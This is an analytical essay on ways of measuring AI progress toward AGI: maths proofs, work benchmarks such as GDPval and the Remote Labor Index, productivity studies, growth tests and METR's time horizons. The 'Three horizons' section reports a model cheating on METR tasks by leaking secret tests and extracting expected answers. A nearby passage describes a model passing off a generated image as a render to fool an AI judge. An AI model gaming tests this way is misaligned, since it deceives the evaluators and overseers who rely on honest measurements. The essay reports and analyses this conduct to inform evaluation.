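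Because of the Lean requirement, these scores understate mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in English. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the English version could cite.

Other projects have also reported how many problems they tried. Liu and Adamczewski and Bloom give these figures:

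| Project | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia, February 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 open ones, without human help |
| First Proof, first round, February 2026 | 10 lemmas from current research, already proved privately | About 5 by OpenAI's model, 6 by Aletheia |
| A formal proof-search agent, 2026 | 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | 9 |
| Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 conjectures | 2 |

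The rates are not comparable because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. First Proof's lemmas had short, unpublished proofs, so its solvers knew each was within reach.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 previously unsolved problems, many through one release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's releases in September and October

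On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, had found a "blow-up" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In a blow-up, a smooth flow breaks down within a finite time. Whether this can happen in three dimensions is another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean had checked the result.

The proof applies an outside force to the fluid. Scientific American considers the Clay problem solved as written, but not the version many experts imagine, which has no such force. Liu adds that critics dispute whether the Lean statement captures the informal one. The Riemann proof avoided that dispute because Mathlib already had an accepted statement. There is also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, insists that the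 key ideas belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Some researchers also suspected that key ideas in OpenAI's August results came from their own unpublished work. A proof checker can't settle who deserves credit because it doesn't check where an argument came from.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the unforced equations, which they produced with a great deal of help from AI. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but according to Liu's November notes, nobody had independently checked it yet and the numerical part had not been released.

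In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. If all of them are right, that suggests a success rate of about 9 per cent counting families, or 18 per cent counting manuscripts. About half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's group ran its error-finding agent on 11 of the preprints and found mistakes in all of them. The group has an interest in showing that its tool works, and a mistake does not always invalidate a proof. Still, the unverified manuscripts remain claims for now, whereas a sound Lean proof establishes a result if the formal statement correctly expresses the problem.

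Undisclosed failures make it hard to know how often AI solves open problems, but they don't invalidate a correct proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the achievements up to July an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research. Selective reporting is also a weaker objection to the Riemann proof than to a list of obscure theorems. There are too few problems that famous for a company to have tried thousands of them and announced whichever one it solved.

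### The advantage of a reliable checker

Suppose that a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them include at least one correct proof is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A checker such as Lean lets the model's user discard failed attempts automatically, instead of reading 1,000 plausible arguments to find the good one. A developer can also use the checker during training to reward only the attempts that succeed.

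Most work has no such check. No program can certify that a legal strategy is sound or that a reorganisation will help a firm, and a mistake may take months to become apparent. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about tasks with a quick and reliable test, such as some kinds of programming, than about management or law. Even in mathematics, models miss errors when they check ordinary prose. In one of Liu's case studies, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a number-theory paper over 12 rounds without noticing a mistake that his group's agent later found.

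The limit is not absolute, however. The 18-page disproof in May was a correct and original argument that OpenAI's model wrote in English, and nine mathematicians verified and explained it afterwards. People had no quick way to know that it was correct, but that is often a problem with human experts too.

Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their benchmark supplies the questions, whereas much of a mathematician's skill lies in finding a question worth asking. Alpöge, Erdős and Riemann each helped find the questions that the models worked on.

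### Musk and LeCun

On 22 November Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, replied to a post on X about the proof, declaring that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He also welcomed everyone to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological progress. El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not identify the model he meant or present specific evidence.

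Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied the same day in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

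LeCun and Musk disagree about how broad an AI's abilities have to be. Musk treats one extraordinary achievement as enough, though he did not claim that robots can match children, and LeCun did not question the proof. The mathematician Kit Yates takes a more limited view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), where he expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. Because AI's abilities are jagged, it could have done that without overtaking people in easier ones.

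Superintelligence has to cover most or all cognitive tasks, so Musk's conclusion doesn't follow from a single proof, especially one that an expert steered. LeCun's comparison also has weaknesses. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, and another that driverless taxis carry passengers today, even if they can't go everywhere. His examples are also mostly physical. They count heavily against a system if AGI has to include driving and manual work, but several definitions exclude it. To answer Musk under those definitions, LeCun would have needed to name a mental task that ordinary people can do but the best models still can't.

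## Real work and the economy as tests

A proof is evidence about a field in which software can check the answer. Nadella's alternative to benchmarks covers everything that people sell. He would look for a world economy growing by 10 per cent a year. An economy that grows by a fraction $g$ each year doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, which is about 7 years at 10 per cent and 35 years at 2 per cent. World output has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year after inflation, so it doubles in about 23 years. Rich countries have grown by a little under 2 per cent.

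Nadella was imprecise about the threshold. In the same answer to Patel, he mentioned 10 per cent, 7 per cent, and 5 per cent after inflation for the developed world. He also said the developed world's 2 per cent growth is zero after inflation, but the 2 per cent is already adjusted for inflation.

Nadella wanted growth like that of the Industrial Revolution. Most economic historians estimate that the British economy grew by 1 to 2.5 per cent a year between 1780 and 1870, so the Industrial Revolution would have failed his test. China grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had, but the world as a whole never has. An AI system could therefore be very important and still raise growth by far less than Nadella's test requires. Tests on samples of paid work could detect such a system much earlier.

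### GDPval

OpenAI built one of these tests, GDPval, because it considers adoption and growth figures "lagging indicators" (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Electricity and computers, for example, took years or decades to spread. GDPval covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output, and within each sector about five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

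To grade a result, another expert in the occupation compares it with a professional's work, without being told which is which. When OpenAI published the test in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent of its results rated as good as the professional's or better. A rival's model came first, so OpenAI probably hadn't tailored the test to its own. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

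These judgements are noisy. Two human graders agreed on 71 per cent of comparisons, and they could sometimes guess which result came from a machine (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name). Presentation also mattered. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its documents for errors and bad layout, its win rate rose by 5 points. Clients care about layout too, so the gain is legitimate, but it required no new professional knowledge.

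GDPval has a more serious limitation for judging whether AI can do a job. Each task comes with a full description and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants and who has the figures. The tasks also leave out conversations with colleagues and software that only one company uses. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Brand and Burnham add that about 5 per cent of the tasks have become easier over time. For example, one task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now look up.

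Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares the models with one another, so the results rank models but don't show how they compare with professionals. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5 by more than 100 points on this version, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1. Fewer turns can make a model cheaper to use, but they don't show that its work is better.

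### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from work that clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. They then added projects from other sources and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240. One project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

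Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. This is close to Ben Mann's idea of testing AI by whether an employer would hire it, applied to a single project. The best scores have risen as follows:

| Date | Best system | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
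| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

(The July figure was 16.1 per cent when *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported it.) *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reproduces the ranking of 10 November, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, says the best score doubles every three months. That fits the table, since going from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent takes four doublings. But the best score can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

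In February 2026 the best scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both were fair measurements, but of different work, so anyone who saw only one would have badly misjudged how much office work AI could do. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly involve images, sound and 3D models, and many have dozens of details that must be consistent. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 46 per cent of the early failures involved amateurish quality and 36 per cent involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon.

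Some of the rise on the index came from better test conditions. Models originally had one hour and $30 for each project. By July they had 24 hours, $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), more software, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back. The extra time and software probably explain little, because Opus 4.5 already had much of both and still scored about 4 per cent. The critic and the larger budgets may explain more. But real customers can use those too, so the later scores are a better guide to what AI can do for them.

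If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure was lower because many projects didn't reach the limit, but a customer would also have to pay someone to find the good results among the bad. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, spending $150 on every project would come to about $360 per success.

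### Preparing for tests of real work

A developer can train for freelance projects just as it can train for puzzles. Of the 240 projects, 230 are secret, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but the kind of work they involve is public. OpenAI has published 220 GDPval tasks and an automated grader, which a developer could use for practice.

An automated grader can match people's pass rates on older models but pass far more of newer models' work than people do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the team tuned until it passed about as many projects by older models as people did, roughly 3 per cent. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.25 per cent. For Opus 4.8, also newer, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 per cent.

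In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model. A person who opens the 3D model in the right program can see the mismatch at once, but the AI judge often can't operate the program well enough. A developer that rewarded its AI models for satisfying such a judge would be training them to make convincing fakes. The published scores avoid this problem because people do the grading, although people with limited time can also miss things.

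Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 per cent on the November ranking and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3. Such a large gain between consecutive versions could come from better general skills or from practice on similar projects. Researchers could find out by testing both models on new projects from the 20 or so eligible Upwork categories that the index doesn't include. If Fable 5.2 has the same lead there, the improvement is broad.

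Tests by Epoch AI suggest that models still lack a good deal of what real work requires. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index, and none met the standard for an employee.

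A model that scores 65 per cent on a list of requirements may be able to do much less than 65 per cent of the job. If a report has to meet ten requirements, and the model has a 65 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only about once in 75 attempts. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same reports, so the rate will be higher, but an employer may still have to check every report to find the ones that need more work. Epoch is also just one small research organisation, and its staff were judging whether AI could replace them, though they know better than anyone what the work requires.

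Chollet defines AGI by how quickly a system learns new work, so practice on freelance projects would make the score less informative. Under OpenAI's charter, it wouldn't matter how the system had learned, as long as its skill extended to most of the work that people pay for. The best model still scores below half on the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out manual work, long-running projects and anything that involves talking to the client. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* bases its "almost AGI" verdict on a definition limited to intellectual tasks at a computer, and concedes that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

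### What programmers produced

Programmers adopted AI earlier than most workers, so researchers have had time to study how it changes programmers' output. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers. Those given an early assistant that suggested how to complete a line of code finished 26 per cent more tasks, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 46 per cent.

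METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in a smaller trial in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

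The two results don't contradict each other. In the company trials, the less experienced developers gained most, whereas METR's developers already knew their code so well that an assistant had less to offer. Better models may also have changed the result since. In a follow-up described in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less. Many developers had refused to do some tasks without AI, and METR thought that losing those tasks probably made the gain look smaller than it was. The error in the developers' own estimates is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

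Agents that write whole programs have raised activity much further, but activity is easy to inflate. A programmer who needs more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) can split one change into two, and someone still has to review both.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI's effect on finished software as well as on code. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI, and compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete. The cumulative rise was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. But MIT Sloan reports that developers produced only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases (versions of a program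 that people can use). For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Total use could stay flat even if apps improved, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may simply take users from a worse one. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so some of the extra code might have appeared anyway if developers took up a new tool just as they started a busy project.

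### Why faster tasks add so little output

Suppose that writing code takes up 30 of every 100 hours of work at a software company. The other 70 go to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 30 hours shrink to 3, and the same product now takes 73 hours. In the 27 hours saved, staff can start on the next product, so output rises by a factor of

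$$\frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3/10} \approx 1.37$$

or 37 per cent. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only 43 per cent. The result changes greatly as AI speeds up more of the work:

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

Demirer and colleagues describe the same effect with an economic measure called the elasticity of substitution. It is high when one input can easily replace another, as butter can replace margarine, and low when each is nearly useless without the other, as with left and right shoes. Their estimate for AI and human effort is 0.25, which is low. In a standard model with that elasticity, and with the two inputs equally important, output is

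$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the work that AI does and $H$ the human effort, both starting at 1. If $A$ rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ rises to 1.24. Unlimited AI work would raise it only to 1.26. (The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.) Human reviewers then hold back production so much that further improvements in code writing make almost no difference.

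The elasticity reflects the tools and working methods of the period Demirer and colleagues studied. If an AI system learned to review code as reliably as a senior programmer, reviewing would move from $H$ to $A$, and the old estimate would no longer apply. A small rise in output is therefore good evidence that current tools leave important parts of the job to people, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen when tools can do those parts too. As the table shows, most of the gain comes from automating the last parts of the work.

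### Adoption, profits and freelance work

Many firms have not yet adopted AI. A US Census Bureau survey of firms of all sizes found that the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

That weighs against any claim that AI has already transformed most firms. Even at firms that use AI, profit is an imperfect measure of what it can do. If every accounting firm halves its costs with the same software, competition will push down fees, and clients will get most of the benefit. A survey that records only whether AI has raised profits also can't distinguish a 1 per cent increase from a 20 per cent one.

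Freelancers should be among the first to notice if AI can do two fifths of their projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies would like people to believe that AI and freelancers complement each other, so independent figures would be more persuasive. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. Total Dutch self-employment also fell, mainly because the authorities had become stricter about employers who pass off staff as freelancers. The Dutch statistics office doesn't say whether AI played any part.

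### Growth as the criterion

The best argument for Nadella's test is that an AI company can't pass it by preparing for it. A developer can train a model on sample projects, but the world's output depends on what billions of people choose to buy. The test also measures something users care about, unlike coloured grid puzzles, which few people need to solve.

Growth figures can still mislead. Ireland's reported output jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. Such transfers largely cancel out in world output, but data centres count towards it when companies build them, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for them. Patel suggested that a company expecting 10 per cent growth should spend $800 billion instead of $80 billion. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, that increase alone would add 0.7 percentage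 points to growth that year. Nadella anticipated this problem when he said that growth "can't just be supply-side", and he watches what customers pay to use AI as an earlier sign of demand.

Official statistics can also miss real gains. Suppose a million people used to pay a lawyer $300 for a simple will, and now get an equally good one from a chatbot they already subscribe to. They are better off by $300 million, but spending on legal services falls by the same amount. Statisticians should record this as a fall in the price of wills, but they have trouble doing so when a nearly free product replaces a paid service. Such errors could hide about a percentage point of growth, but hardly the difference between 3 and 10 per cent.

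Delay is a more serious problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stressed it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and later gave it as one reason for denying that AGI is a milestone. In their view, a "normal" technology can still be important, and their comparisons include electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained most from electric motors in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

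Nadella largely agrees with them, which weakens his own test. He told Patel that the main obstacle is changing how people work. Before spreadsheets and email, Microsoft's offices faxed their sales figures to one another, and the forecast might be ready only just before the next quarter. The benefits came once people had reorganised the whole process around the software. He also thought that firms can't hand important decisions to AI until the law settles who is liable for them. If he is right, AGI could exist for years before it showed up in the growth figures.

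Patel took the opposing view in a December 2025 essay, arguing that people use slow adoption to excuse the models' lack of ability. A system that could do everything an office worker does would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Firms regularly hire people despite the cost and risk, so they would hire such a system quickly. On this view, the modest effects so far are evidence that current systems are not AGI.

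The disagreement depends on how much a firm must reorganise before it can use a system. The electric motor required a new factory because it couldn't do anything a worker did. An AI that fits into an existing job, attends the meetings and asks when something is unclear would require much less reorganisation. Today's systems are in between. They can do many tasks, but people must supply the context and check the results, so firms do have to reorganise around them. Patel's argument is therefore convincing for a full substitute for an office worker, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is convincing for the tools that exist now. Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence about a system released that September. If growth is still ordinary in 2031, that will be much stronger evidence that no such substitute was available in 2026.

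Economic growth could also rise too late to serve as a warning if AI first speeds up work at AI companies, which don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. This estimate covers only one company, which is unusually well placed to use its own models. But the world economy is so large that even a much greater speedup there would barely change global growth at first.

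## Trend lines and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Economic growth may rise too late to serve as a warning, so forecasters look for a measure that rises earlier. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has grown steadily enough that people extrapolate the trend to predict when some very capable system will arrive. If gaming has inflated the horizons, the predicted date is too early, and a short calculation shows by how much.

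### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to task length, which one can write as

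$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ the model's 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ a number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half. With $h$ at 2 hours and $\beta = 1$, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

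A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

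### How fast the horizon grows

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the time that the best models' horizon takes to double:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress since 2023 looked faster on the enlarged task set mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but the comparison shows how much the trend depends on which tasks are included.

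Long tasks were the weakest part of the set. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

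METR responded to this problem in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

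The doubling times in use therefore range from 3.6 months to about seven months, which is the long-run figure. The horizon has to double about 5.6 times ($\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$) to grow from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, it would reach a work year in about May 2028 at the fast rate and around the start of 2030 at the slow one.

### What the tasks leave out

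Nobody has shown that a work year, or any other horizon, amounts to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point soon after the first chart appeared, when many readers read the chart as a forecast of AGI within five years.

The older tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and security, and a program can score them. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because if the human times are all too long by the same factor, the horizons are also too long but their growth rate is right. METR's *How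 Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary software, and reports similar exponential growth there, though from very different levels.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus calls it a flawed premise to measure a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it. Human time is a poor guide to difficulty for machines in general. For example, a computer can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person several minutes by hand. Within METR's set of tasks, though, models do fail more often on the ones that take people longer. The objection is stronger when someone applies the horizon to work unlike the tasks that METR tested.

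The November update included some work of that kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has the quick, reliable check that helped AI so much in mathematics.

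### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends enormously on how METR counts such attempts:

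| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first value would put Sol level with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, while the last is nearly seven work weeks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

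Counting a cheat as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task without cheating. Dropping the cheats leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Any cheating that METR missed would raise all three values.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to reach a safety judgement in June, but it means that Sol can't also serve as fresh evidence for the trend. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

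### What gaming does to a date

Suppose that the measured horizon is $H$ today and doubles every $d$ months. It will reach a threshold $T$ after $d\log_2(T/H)$ months. Now suppose that gaming has overstated every horizon by a factor $k$, so that the true horizon today is $H/k$. The wait becomes

$$d\log_2\frac{kT}{H} = d\log_2\frac{T}{H} + d\log_2 k$$

so the date slips by $d\log_2 k$ months:

| Horizons overstated by a factor of | Delay if $d$ = 4 months | Delay if $d$ = 7 months |
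|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 24 (Sol's highest value against its lowest) | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

Exponential growth quickly makes up for even large measurement errors, because a tenfold overstatement equals just over three doublings. Someone who expects a work-year horizon in 2028 and learns that all the measurements were ten times too high should move the date to 2029 or 2030, as long as the true horizon is doubling at the measured rate.

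The measured growth rate is too high if the overstatement is growing. If the measured horizon doubled every four months, or three times a year, and the overstatement doubled once a year, the true horizon would double only twice a year, or every six months. It would then take 34 months instead of 23 to grow from a work week to a work year. If the overstatement also doubled every four months, the true horizon wouldn't be growing at all.

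Sol's record makes some growth in cheating plausible. But METR counts detected cheating as failure, so only undetected cheating can inflate its usual estimates, and the overstatement would double only if reviewers missed far more cheating each year. Contamination is also less likely than on most benchmarks, because METR has not published most of its problems.

### If the trend measures the wrong thing, or bends

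The calculation assumes that the horizon measures the ability in question and that its growth continues. Both assumptions could fail without any gaming. A test on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed actual research tasks at the company on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
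| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's curve to these figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50 per cent horizon rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend, but METR's estimate for Astra is about 40 hours, some 18 times the October figure. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changes on the same curves, rising from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to two points and three of the four horizons lie outside the range that OpenAI reported.

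In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam relies on the 80 per cent level and calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and that the gap is widening. A constant factor of 33 would delay a forecast by only 20 months at a four-month doubling time. A widening gap matters much more, because it means the real horizon is growing more slowly than the chart suggests.

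Naam's data have a great advantage over a benchmark because they come from real work, but the mix of tasks may change. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. Success also varies with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The horizon a forecaster should use depends on how easily someone can spot the failures.

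Progress could also speed up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which attributed about 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to its use of its own AI for research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders can't check it. If AI does shorten each doubling, dates move a long way. Let the first doubling take four months and each later one 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then less than

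$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

A horizon can't become infinite in 40 months, so the formula must break down before then. Still, the change that turns steady growth into explosive growth is too small to notice in a noisy chart.

Growth could slow as well. Part of the recent pace probably came from companies devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and they can't keep raising that share once it makes up most of the total.

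### How definitions move the date

Surveys and forecasting sites ask people for a date directly, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, has two well-known questions. The first asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI, meaning one system that can:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell machines from people;
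- score at least 90 per cent on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to;
- match the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance test, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The second asks about the "first general AI system", which must:

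- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who are trying to expose it;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- average 90 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject;
- solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

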